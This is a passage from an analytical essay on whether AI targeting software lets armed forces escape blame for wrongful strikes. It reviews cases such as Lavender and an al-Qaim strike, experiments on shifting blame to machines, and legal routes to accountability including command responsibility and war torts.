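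The case supports a broader objection to the cover argument. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues that it is generally very hard to use computers to dodge accountability. When a large company's application causes harm, people can easily identify the problem and pressure the company, and engineers can reprogram the application more easily than anyone can reform a crowd of strangers.

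This describes Moffatt's situation well. He had a screenshot of the conversation, he knew which company ran the website, and a tribunal could order that company to pay even though nobody could explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Al-Rawi's family had none of these advantages. The military held any records, could not say whether software had helped to choose the target, and decided for itself whether to pay. Whether a computer makes accountability easier or harder therefore depends a good deal on who holds the evidence and who can give the institution orders. Moffatt's small-claims ruling also does not bind other courts, and it concerned a few hundred dollars that the airline could easily afford.

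### Four questions that test for cover

An investigator who hears that the software was at fault can start by asking who chose the threshold. Suppose the air force had tested its tool at two settings before the workshop strike.

| Threshold | Sites listed each week | Wrong sites among them | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 80 | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would add 30 sites a week, and 6 of them would be wrong. The workshop, which scored 87, belonged to this added group. A spokesperson who said the software was 90% accurate would be right about the whole list but would conceal that one in five of the added sites was a mistake. If the general's staff had lowered the threshold to reach the quota of eighty, the software listed the workshop only because they had set it to include less certain sites.

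The investigator should then ask *who knew the error rate*. Anyone who had seen these figures could not call the eight wrong sites unforeseeable, even without knowing which eight they would be. If nobody had seen any figures, the investigator should find out who decided to use the tool without them. The investigator should also check that the institution cites the right figure. The Houston district defended its software by saying that it reliably measured students' progress, which is different from measuring how much a particular teacher contributed. The American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that rankings of teachers based on such measures are unstable even under the best conditions.

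Asking who gained from the speed helps identify people an inquiry might otherwise miss. General Michael Kurilla, who ran the American bombing campaign against Iran in 2025, said that his command had built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* also quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who praised Palantir's software for replacing eight or nine systems between which people had moved information by hand. Commanders gain a faster campaign, and the company gains a satisfied customer. These benefits do not show that anyone wanted to escape blame, and speed can also protect soldiers, for example by letting them destroy a launcher before it fires. But an inquiry should interview the people who sought the speed, as well as the analyst, and have them explain what they gave up for it.

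The most revealing question is whether the institution would have defended the same policy if people had carried it out by hand. Suppose the general had ordered forty clerks in writing to list any building that vans visited at night, to spend two minutes on each and to accept that one in ten would be wrong. If the air force would have been ashamed of that order but is comfortable with software that does the same, the software is making the policy look better than it is.

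A fair comparison must keep the error rate, the available evidence and the amount of checking the same, and change only whether clerks or software do the work. Otherwise it would count against software merely for being faster or more accurate than clerks. The result may also favour the institution. If the air force had openly defended the clerks' order, its software would be giving it little extra protection from blame. The policy could still be indefensible, because the comparison tests only whether the machine changes how people judge the conduct.

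### When officials insist that humans decide

In public, armed forces generally say that humans make the decisions, although the cover argument suggests they will blame their machines. Lyngaas reports that in 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added, "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. The Israeli military also says that its analysts and commanders decide. After al-Rawi's death, US Central Command said it had found no sign of AI, although it could have tried to blame the software.

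An institution that planned to blame the machine would be unwise to keep announcing that the machine decides nothing, so the Pentagon's announcements defeat the simplest form of the argument. They also have some value for accountability, because senators can quote Hegseth's words back to the Pentagon if it ever blames an algorithm.

They do not identify the human, however, and the chain of command in the workshop strike includes both the major and the general. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying how much, and Lyngaas notes that the law does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process armed forces may use AI. Hegseth's statement would therefore be true whether an officer studied a target for a day or approved one every minute.

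If the person who signed had little chance to decide otherwise, their signature shields the institution in place of the machine. That person can then cite the software in their own defence. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer who worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an investigation of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. It's the right question, but an inquiry could put it to the wrong person. The air force says the major made the decision, not the software, and the major says it was reasonable to trust software that the air force had approved. If both answers are accepted, nobody has to explain why the air force approved the software or demanded eighty targets a week. An inquiry should also put Corn's question to the people who chose the software and set the pace.

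If critics treat both "the machine did it" and "a human did it" as evasions, nothing an armed force says can count against the cover argument. They need to describe what an institution without cover would do. After a wrongful strike, it would identify the post that approved the attack, preserve a record of what the person in that post saw, and let someone independent question both the approver and the people who chose the settings. A force that did this would provide strong evidence against the argument, even if the inquiry found nobody at fault. Hegseth's statement is compatible with the Pentagon acting this way or not, so it proves little until the Pentagon has to apply it to a particular death.

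### Claims of deliberate evasion in Gaza

The most serious accusation is that a state uses AI to escape responsibility. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* argues that automated targeting lets governments deny intent, shift blame onto machines and present mass casualties as the tragic result of algorithmic error. This is mainly an argument about what the technology makes possible. To show that Israel has used it this way, critics would need evidence such as an official statement blaming the software for particular deaths, or internal messages that discussed doing so.

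The military says that analysts, not Lavender, identify militants, which is evidence against this version of the charge. If that is false, it conceals how much the military relied on the software and makes individual analysts look more responsible than they were. This would still protect the people who set the policy, but without blaming an algorithm.

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described commanders who wanted more targets, faster. Their accounts, if accurate, are evidence that commanders knowingly accepted a high risk to civilians. But a commander could accept that risk without ever thinking about how to avoid blame for it. The charge of genocide is a separate question because it concerns an intent to destroy a group.

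The evidence is mixed on whether the army would have defended the policy if people had carried it out by hand. According to the officers, the army dropped its long cross-check of evidence while relying on a machine-made list, which suggests that the software made a weaker check seem acceptable. But the army loosened other rules at the same time, including its limits on civilian deaths, so it might also have relaxed the checks on a list compiled by people.

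After killing people, the army reportedly recorded them as terrorists because an algorithm had marked them. This practice comes closer to showing evasion, because it would use the software's output to remove the evidence of the software's mistakes. The report is second-hand. An investigator could test it by comparing the army's entries for a sample of the dead with accounts from their employers, hospitals and families, and by asking who wrote the recording rule and whether anyone warned them what it would hide.

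## Experiments on whether a machine reduces blame and restraint

The cover argument relies on the claims that observers blame a decision-maker less when a machine took part in the decision, and that decision-makers show less restraint when a machine takes part, because they feel less responsible or expect less blame. Economists and psychologists have tested parts of both claims, mostly with students playing games for small sums and members of the public judging hypothetical strikes.

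### Delegating an unfair choice to a person or a die

Some organisations pay an outsider to take the blame for unpopular decisions. One American consultancy advertised that a temporary executive could make such decisions and leave, so that the permanent leadership would start "untainted" by resentment. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes this advertisement and then measures how much blame a person can shift.

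Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one each for the other two. A could also hand the choice to B, who could not refuse it. One of the two players who stood to lose could then give up one point to deduct up to seven from the others. A point was worth three Swiss francs, or about $2.40.

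In the main version, which had 144 participants, A lost an average of 4.27 points for choosing the unfair division directly. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost only 1.31 points on average and B lost 3.96. Delegating spared A about 69% of the punishment, even though A could have guaranteed a fair result.

In another version, with 132 participants, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair division. Delegating to the die reduced A's punishment from 4.64 points to 2.98, or by about 36%, a smaller reduction than delegating to a person produced.

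Targeting software is like the die in that nobody can punish it, and like player B in that people may treat its output as somebody's decision. The two versions therefore suggest a rough range for how much blame might shift to software, though neither involved software that gave advice.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the results with a measure of responsibility based on how much each person raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose an observer expects an unfair division 30% of the time before anyone acts. If delegating raises the chance to 40% and B's choice then raises it to 100%, A caused 10 of the 70 percentage points and so has one seventh of the responsibility, while B has the rest. If a die makes the choice instead of B, A has all the responsibility, because chance cannot be responsible for anything. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal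 payoffs or unkind intentions, although it overestimated how much players would punish people who used the die.

The measure depends on what the observer knows. An observer who knows that the general's quota doubled the chance of a wrongful strike would assign the general much more responsibility than one who knows only that the major approved the workshop.

### What delegation did to restraint

Delegation was partly a way to avoid punishment. When nobody could punish them, 17% of the A players delegated, compared with 56% when somebody could. When 96 other students played ten rounds, the share of A players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The punishers did not become harsher towards delegators over the ten rounds.

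These games also give evidence for the weakest step in the cover argument, the claim that people take less care when they expect less punishment. When A players could not delegate, 65% chose the unfair division if nobody could punish them, compared with 38% if somebody could.

Yet the option to delegate did not increase unfairness overall. When punishment was possible, 39% of groups ended with the unfair division with delegation, compared with 38% without it. Many of the B players chose the fair division, although it earned them four points less. The two versions had only 36 and 32 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that a delegate with a conscience can replace some of the restraint that the delegator gives up, but targeting software provides no such restraint unless somebody builds it in.

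### Delegating a task to an algorithm

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people escape more punishment by delegating to an algorithm than to a person. They recruited 149 people at a German university in 2019. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine whether a stranger received a bonus. The delegate was another person for 76 participants and an algorithm for 73. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make mistakes as often as the people in the room did.

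The stranger could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. Strangers stated in advance what they would do in each situation. The table shows their average adjustments after a wrong answer.

| Source of the wrong answer | Participants who could delegate to a person | Participants who could delegate to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's own work | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
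| The delegate | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |

All four averages are positive, so strangers usually gave a small reward even after a failure, and "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. Delegating to a person made a difference of 10 cents, which could easily be chance. Delegating to an algorithm made a difference of 44 cents (p = 0.041). If delegation had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 4% of the time.

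Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. That conclusion requires the 44-cent difference to be reliably larger than the 10-cent one, but they report only a separate test for each group. Their published averages and p-values imply a p-value of roughly 0.2 for the direct comparison. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that machines offer more protection than human delegates.

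The participants did not appear to seek that protection either. About 56% delegated when the delegate was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, which suggests they mainly wanted the stranger to get the bonus.

By contrast, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which observers considered selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, though observers punished both equally. Advice leaves the final choice with a person, as decision-support software does, so this experiment is closer to the major's situation than Feier's is. If the result holds for strikes, the major might receive more blame for trusting the software's score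 than for trusting an analyst's opinion, which would fit Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

### Judging pilots and machines in an invented strike

Other researchers ask people to judge a story about a military decision. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys in which a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to choose between firing a missile at a terrorist compound, which risked killing a child, and cancelling the strike, which risked a terrorist attack.

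More than 80% of those willing to judge the machines thought that the missile should be launched, and they applied the same standard to the pilot. But they blamed humans and machines differently, depending on whether the decision was to launch or to cancel. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a social structure that can justify the pilot's decision, and are less ready to see a machine that way. For example, an observer might excuse a pilot for relying on superiors, but not think of a drone as having superiors in the same sense.

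Many participants rejected the question. Only 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and only 51% about the drone. The comparison also concerned only whoever or whatever made the choice, so it does not show whether the officers who deployed the machine would escape blame.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public for *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*. They varied how much of a drone's operation the machine controlled and asked participants how much they blamed the operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Participants blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous.

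The cover argument predicts this, but a fair observer should also respond this way, because an operator with less control usually deserves less blame. Institutional cover depends on whether the blame moves to the people who chose the machine. Suppose blame for the operator fell from 60 to 30 on a 100-point scale. If blame for the commander rose from 40 to 70, blame would have shifted towards the person with more control. If the commander's score stayed at 40, the institution would have gained some protection.

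In research led by the psychologist Rael Dawtry at the University of Essex, reported in *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), participants read about otherwise identical incidents and held a robot more responsible for civilian deaths when it was described as more advanced. An armed force that advertises its software as intelligent could therefore lead the public to blame the software more for a wrongful strike, though this would not necessarily reduce the blame placed on the force itself.

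*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes earlier research that offers the best hint that people can blame a machine without extending that blame to those behind it. Participants read stories based on real, publicised AI failures. When a story involved a moral violation, they attributed more wrongdoing to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another experiment cited there, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot about equally, so the effect may depend heavily on the story.

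People who do dangerous work themselves may still hold the nearest human responsible. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), 18 of 34 fire-service staff held the onboard crew mainly responsible under both driving conditions. One respondent emphasised the driver's responsibility but acknowledged that management and unexpected system failures could also matter. The survey was small and concerned hypothetical ambulances, but its participants knew emergency work better than most people do.

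### Whether the public demands accountability

Even if the public recognises that a weapon makes accountability harder, it may not hold this against the government that uses it. *Algorithmic Aversion*, a June 2022 survey experiment, described a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria to 999 Americans and asked whether the commander should attack a suspected training camp with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one.

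Only 7% of participants preferred the autonomous drone when they had no information about accuracy. But if the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds that a participant preferred the autonomous drone were about ten times as high as when the risks were equal.

Some participants also read that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk and would be held accountable for unlawful civilian deaths. This made no significant difference to their choice. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than by a remote-controlled one, and 55% thought the same of moral responsibility. These beliefs did not predict which drone people preferred.

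If these answers reflect how people vote, a government gains little politically from promising that officers will answer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes, and much more from showing that the weapon is accurate. That would weaken one of the pressures that might otherwise prevent institutional cover. However, participants chose a weapon before any strike took place, and they might care much more about accountability after seeing the names and photographs of the dead. A sentence about accountable officers may also not have convinced them that anyone would be punished.

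### Cummings's moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, focused on the person making the decision rather than on observers. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she argued that a computer interface can create a *moral buffer*, a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves from the harm they do. She distinguished this from the psychologist Albert Bandura's *moral disengagement*, in which people switch off their own moral standards in order to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer comes from an object or process, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, and can make disengagement easier.

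Cummings's example outside war is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. But if it has often been right, busy staff may begin to follow it by default and feel that the computer, not they, decided to withdraw life support. Cummings also criticises a cruise missile planning tool that had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She worries that such a design could make planning an attack feel like a game.

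The idea draws on research into how distance affects people's willingness to harm others. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. According to Cummings, 70% of participants refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% did when the victim was elsewhere and out of contact. The military psychologist Dave Grossman argued that soldiers become less reluctant to kill as they get further from the enemy, and that screens and thermal sights add emotional distance.

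Cummings also cites evidence that people treat computers as agents. Airline pilots ask "What is it doing?" about their automated systems. In interviews, 29 male computer science students attributed at least some responsibility for computer errors to the computer. Cummings infers from this that people who see a computer as responsible may feel less responsible themselves.

The inference is plausible, but none of these sources tests it directly. Milgram varied the participants' distance from the victim, but no computer recommended the shocks. The students discussed computers' responsibility but did not use a computer to harm anyone. A major who approves strikes from an office is already far from the victims, whether a person or a program nominated them. An experiment to isolate a moral buffer created by software would have to keep the distance, the image and the target the same, and change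 only the source of the recommendation.

Cummings's paper also cites a flight simulation experiment in which participants who were told they would have to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from over-relying on automation and performed better overall. Like the Zurich games, this suggests that expecting to answer for a decision can make people more careful. Cummings also recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, since people tend to make less effort in groups. In targeting, however, removing a reviewer may also remove someone who would have noticed a mistake.

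### Feeling responsible with little or no choice

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when an AI limits their choices. They analysed data from 274 people recruited online, who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as a broken camera or bad weather, and had seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always displayed six responses, but the AI could block some as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. Participants could also reject them all.

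In the last flight, every option led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those who had only one option felt significantly less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference.

People with one option were partly right to feel less responsible, because the AI had removed nearly all their control, so the experiment isn't evidence that machines make people excuse themselves irrationally. It also had no group whose options a human supervisor restricted, so it can't show that the AI mattered more than the restriction.

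The finding about two options is more troubling. If a second option makes people feel as responsible as six do, an institution could make a reviewer feel responsible without giving them much real control. The option to reject everything did not have the same effect as a second option. Participants in the single-option group used it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that people did not treat it as a meaningful choice because it could not save the drone. They warn that designers might add "pseudo-choices", which look like alternatives but give the person no way to prevent harm.

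If the major's only alternative to approving a target were to refer it to an officer who approved everything, the major would face a pseudo-choice but might still feel responsible for the strike. An investigator should therefore not treat a reviewer's feeling of responsibility as proof of genuine responsibility, or the absence of that feeling as an excuse, because a careless reviewer may also feel blameless.

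It is less clear whether participants also judged the AI's responsibility differently. The abstract reports no difference between the groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between having one option and having six. Judgements about the developer did not differ significantly, so the blame that participants no longer placed on themselves did not clearly move to the developer.

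### Sharing a decision with a machine

Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel studied how responsible people feel when they share a decision with a machine rather than supervise one. In their game, a participant divides money between themselves and someone else. Feier and colleagues report that players did not feel significantly more or less responsible or guilty when they shared the decision with a machine than when they shared it with another person. Players were slightly less selfish with a machine, but not significantly so.

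This null result counts against the idea that a machine weakens conscience more than a human partner does, though sharing a decision with either may still have an effect. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could delegate the division of money to someone else brought about more selfish outcomes. The delegators felt less responsible, and the delegates felt they were only carrying out orders. A machine partner might have the same effect as a human one, in which case adding software to a targeting staff that already shares its decisions would change little.

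### The evidence side by side

| Study | Participants and task | Main result | Bearing on the cover argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher, delegation to a person | 144 students dividing money | Punishment of the delegator fell from 4.27 points to 1.31 | Strong evidence that people can shift blame, but no machine took part |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, delegation to a die | 132 students dividing money | Punishment fell from 4.64 points to 2.98 | A device that nobody can blame still gives some protection |
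| Feier and colleagues | 149 people delegating puzzles | Strangers gave 44 cents more after an algorithm's failure and 10 cents more after a person's | Weak support, because the gap between the two effects may be chance |
| *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* | People making selfish choices after receiving advice | Observers held users of AI advice more responsible but punished them equally | Contrary |
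| Malle and colleagues | Three surveys about a missile strike | Blame depended on who or what decided, and on the decision | Unclear, because the comparison leaves out the commanders |
| Zwald and colleagues | Representative sample of Americans judging drone mistakes | Blame for the operator fell as autonomy rose | Supports reduced blame for operators, but not necessarily for institutions |
| *Algorithmic Aversion* | 999 Americans choosing a drone | Mentioning accountable officers did not change support | Suggests that lost accountability may cost a government little support |
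| *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* | 34 fire-service staff | 18 held the crew mainly responsible under both conditions | Contrary, though small |
| Faas and colleagues | 274 people supervising a delivery drone | People with one option felt less responsible | Shows an effect of losing choice, not of AI in particular |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel, as Feier and colleagues report | People dividing money with a human or machine partner | No significant difference in felt responsibility or guilt | No support |

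There is much stronger evidence that delegation can shift blame than that delegating to machines shifts more blame than delegating to people. The evidence on restraint from the Zurich games and the flight simulation suggests that people behave better when they expect to answer for their actions, but neither study compares recommendations from people with those from machines. Software could still help people avoid blame if it made delegation easier or more frequent, even if each act of delegation shifted no more blame than before.

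### From small games to armed forces

A player in Zurich risked a few dollars, whereas an officer's decision can kill people and end a career. Larger stakes could make officers more careful than the students were, or give them stronger reasons to seek protection from blame. Training, military law and loyalty to colleagues could also shift the results in either direction. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these tendencies exist than of their strength in a targeting cell.

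The experiments also differ from real strikes in who decides on punishment. In the games, the person who suffered the loss decides, and the researchers tell them exactly who made the choice. After the al-Qaim strike, the American military investigated itself, and al-Rawi's family could not punish anyone. Survey readers also learn what the machine did from the researcher, while the public usually learns it from a spokesperson.

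Most of the experiments leave out concealment, which may be one of the main sources of institutional cover. Bartling and Fischbacher mention an exception, a game by Andreoni and Bernheim in which chance sometimes imposed an unfair division. The person who lost money could not tell whether chance or the other player was responsible, and players tended to hide behind this uncertainty. The setting resembles a strike after which nobody outside the armed force can find out whether software chose the target.

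Most of these experiments are also about individuals, while the argument that machines provide cover from blame is about organisations. A vote, a budget hearing and a court-martial have different consequences for different people. Online samples may offer some evidence of how voters would judge a minister, but they are poor evidence of how a panel of officers would judge a general.

### What a better experiment would measure

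A stronger test of blame would be an experiment in which people read accounts of the workshop strike that differ only in whether clerks or software listed the workshop. Participants would include officers, military lawyers and members of the public. They would rate separately how much they blame the major, the general, the developer and the air force, then choose penalties and say whether they wanted a further inquiry. Some would also learn about the general's quota, to test whether disclosing it removes any protection from blame that the software gives.

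*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* compares the shares of fault that mock jurors assign when the AI can receive some with those they assign when it cannot. The same comparison would be a valuable addition to these experiments. Suppose participants first gave the software 40%, the major 30% and the air force 30%. If removing the software raised the major's share to 65% and the air force's to 35%, most of the machine's blame would have shifted to the nearest operator. If the air force's share rose to 65% instead, blaming the software would have mainly protected the institution.

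The experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one Feier and colleagues observed. They found a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between people who delegated to a machine and people who delegated to a person. With about 75 people in each group, their study could reliably detect only a gap of nearly half a standard deviation or more.

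To test restraint, researchers would have to observe decisions as well as ask about feelings. They could give trained officers closed target files containing planted errors, and tell half of them that colleagues had nominated the targets and the other half that software had. Some officers in each half would also know that they must later defend their approvals to an independent panel. The files would be identical, so any difference in wrong approvals would come from what the officers believed about how the targets were nominated and whether they would have to defend their approvals.

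Suppose expecting to face the panel cut wrong approvals from 40% to 20% when officers thought colleagues had chosen the targets, but only from 40% to 35% when they thought software had. Attributing the choice to software would then have weakened the effect of accountability, as the cover argument predicts. If wrong approvals fell to 20% in both cases, the claim that software reduces restraint would be much weaker, and armed forces would have good evidence that making officers defend their approvals saves lives.

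## Attaching responsibility in law, before and after a strike

If officers take more care when they expect to have to justify their decisions, someone outside their unit needs the power to demand a justification. The law offers several ways to do this after a wrongful death. Prosecutors can charge an individual with a war crime, or charge a commander over subordinates' crimes. One state can claim compensation from another, and relatives can try to sue the company that supplied the weapon. Lawyers developed these routes mainly for wars in which people chose the targets.

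A hypothetical strike shows what happens to each route when a machine chooses the target. An air force sends an armed drone to hunt for military trucks along a road, and the drone picks its own targets after launch. It mistakes a minibus for a troop carrier and kills eleven civilians. In tests, the drone had mistaken one civilian vehicle in fifty for a truck. A colonel chose the road and the hour, and a captain launched the drone.

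### What the accused must have intended or known

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that a person generally commits a war crime only by acting "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly. Prosecutors could charge someone who programmed the drone to attack minibuses, or an officer who recklessly sent into a city a weapon that cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets. Nobody in the example wanted to hit the minibus, so the case depends on recklessness. A Red Cross commentary that Crootof quotes describes recklessness as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Merely failing to seek information is negligence, which can justify discipline but does not normally make someone a war criminal.

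Whether the colonel was reckless depends partly on how many civilian vehicles the drone examined. The chance that it would mistake at least one for a truck was about 10% if it examined five and about 87% if it examined a hundred, assuming that each error was independent of the others. A colonel who knew the error rate and chose the busy road could hardly claim that the mistake was unexpected.

Even 87% may not be enough at the International Criminal Court. Its statute requires intent and knowledge, but it lets a court find that the accused intended a consequence if they knew it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". But Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reads the case law on crimes committed in the conduct of hostilities as requiring direct intent. This roughly means that the accused set out to attack civilians, whereas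 the colonel set out to attack trucks. Bo expects the legal test to move towards what risks the accused knew about and could foresee.

A lower standard would not cover everyone. Bo's earlier work, the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, acknowledges that even *dolus eventualis*, under which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it, could fail in most cases where people and machines work together. Autonomy changes what the people involved perceive. A captain whose screen labels every vehicle may never consciously consider that a "truck" could be a minibus, and so cannot have accepted that risk.

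These rules give commanders a reason to stay ignorant of a weapon's test results. A colonel who reads the test report and sends the drone anyway may face a charge, while one who never asks for the report can say the attack was unforeseen. Prosecutors could argue that avoiding the report was itself reckless, but they would have to show that the colonel avoided it on purpose.

They would also have to show that the attack was somebody's act. Bo cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who doubts whether an attack that results from a system's failure counts as the act of the person who used the system. If nobody can tell why the software mistook the minibus for a truck, it may be impossible to trace the deaths to a particular decision by a programmer.

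Since people increasingly supervise weapons instead of aiming them, Bo expects more cases about failures to intervene. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a similar example, in which a weapon set to attack tanks targets a bus full of civilians. A charge would be easier to bring if the captain saw the minibus on a video feed, had twenty seconds and a working abort button, and did nothing. If the captain had only two seconds, the same charge would punish slow reflexes. When Bo wrote in 2025, no one had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so courts had not tested these arguments.

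### Whether software can be a subordinate

*Command responsibility* makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) lists its elements: the superior had effective control over a subordinate, knew of the crime or had some lesser degree of warning, and failed to take reasonable measures. At the International Criminal Court, it is enough that a military commander "should have known". This lower standard makes the doctrine attractive to lawyers who want to hold a commander liable when a weapon did something nobody intended.

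To hold the colonel liable under command responsibility, a court would have to treat the drone as the subordinate. Spadaro reports that Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias think it could, because a commander can direct an autonomous weapon, confine it to an area and withdraw it, much as with troops. They also argue that the weapon need only carry out the forbidden act, even though it lacks a guilty mind. They compare it to a soldier who has an excuse for a killing, such as diminished mental capacity, and whose commander can still be liable for failing to prevent it.

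Spadaro replies that commanders direct, confine and withdraw every kind of weapon, yet nobody proposes to treat a missile as a subordinate. To establish effective control, courts ask whether the superior could promote people, discipline them or open an investigation. Under the doctrine, a commander must also punish offenders or refer them to the authorities, and no commander can do either to a drone. A soldier is excused only in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never form criminal intent. Human Rights Watch (2015) also concluded that command responsibility could never apply to a robot's acts, because a robot cannot commit the underlying crime.

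Spadaro's argument is more convincing as a reading of current law. Stretching the doctrine would also have a practical drawback, because a court would have to find that the drone committed the offence and the colonel merely failed to stop it, which is close to what an institution would say if it wanted to blame the machine.

Even if a court accepted the drone as a subordinate, it would still have to decide what information should have put the colonel on notice. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Crootof quotes a question from the Human Rights Watch report about whether one robot's unlawful act gives notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. The second answer makes more sense for software, because identical copies share the same faults.

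The doctrine still applies between people. If the captain committed a crime by launching the drone at a road full of minibuses, and the colonel knew of the plan and let it go ahead, the colonel could be liable for the captain's crime. But this requires proof that the captain had a guilty mind, which is very difficult to establish.

### Claims against the state

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty. Crootof argues that a state that fields an autonomous weapon is responsible for the weapon's actions, whether it is more like a rifle or a soldier. If those actions seriously violate the law of armed conflict, the state must make full reparation, which may include restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach and apologising.

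This removes the problem of the guilty mind, but the claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule. Attackers must take precautions to spare civilians, and sending a drone with a known error rate to a busy road looks like a failure to do so. If the air force had tested the drone thoroughly and chosen an empty road at night, it could argue that it made the kind of honest mistake the law tolerates. If that argument succeeded, the state would owe nothing for the eleven deaths.

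Finding a court is the harder problem. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault. Iran was willing to pursue the case for years, and Al-Rawi's family would need Iraq to do the same against a military partner.

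Crootof infers from the settlement that states may be more willing to pay when paying does not mean being labelled criminals. The United States had offered compensation soon after the attack, but it would not accept fault while Iran was calling the attack a "criminal act" and a "massacre".

### Claims against the supplier

The minibus victims' relatives might instead sue the company that built the drone's software. A negligence claim does not require proof of a guilty mind, as a post on the legal site Rethinking SLIC points out. The threat of such claims has made civilian products safer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro contrasts weapons with self-driving cars, for which companies such as Volvo intended to accept full liability for accidental harm. Liability is less clear for weapons because, unlike a car that kills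 a pedestrian, a weapon that kills people may be working properly. The relatives would have to show that it chose these victims because of a defect.

Plaintiffs in the United States would also face immunities. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military suppliers from claims about a product's design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had warned the government of dangers known only to the supplier. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued both the United States and companies involved in making Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because American law bars suits over combat activities in wartime.

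The *Boyle* test is hard to apply to machine learning because a government can specify how often a drone may mistake a minibus for a truck, but not every feature the model learns to rely on. The test's duty to warn is more helpful. A supplier that wants legal protection has a reason to tell the air force about the one-in-fifty error rate, and the air force can then no longer say that it did not know.

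### War torts

A *tort* is a wrong, such as careless driving, for which the injured person can claim compensation even if nobody has committed a crime. In the 2016 article, Crootof proposes that international law should recognise *war torts*, defined there as serious violations of the law of armed conflict for which a state must pay. Domestic courts developed modern tort law after industrial machines began injuring large numbers of strangers without anyone intending it, and Crootof thinks autonomous weapons create similar pressure for new law. The state is the natural defendant because it chooses the weapons, can best make them safer and can afford to pay.

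That version would still give the families no compensation if the air force had made a lawful mistake. In a later article with the same title, Crootof (2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones.

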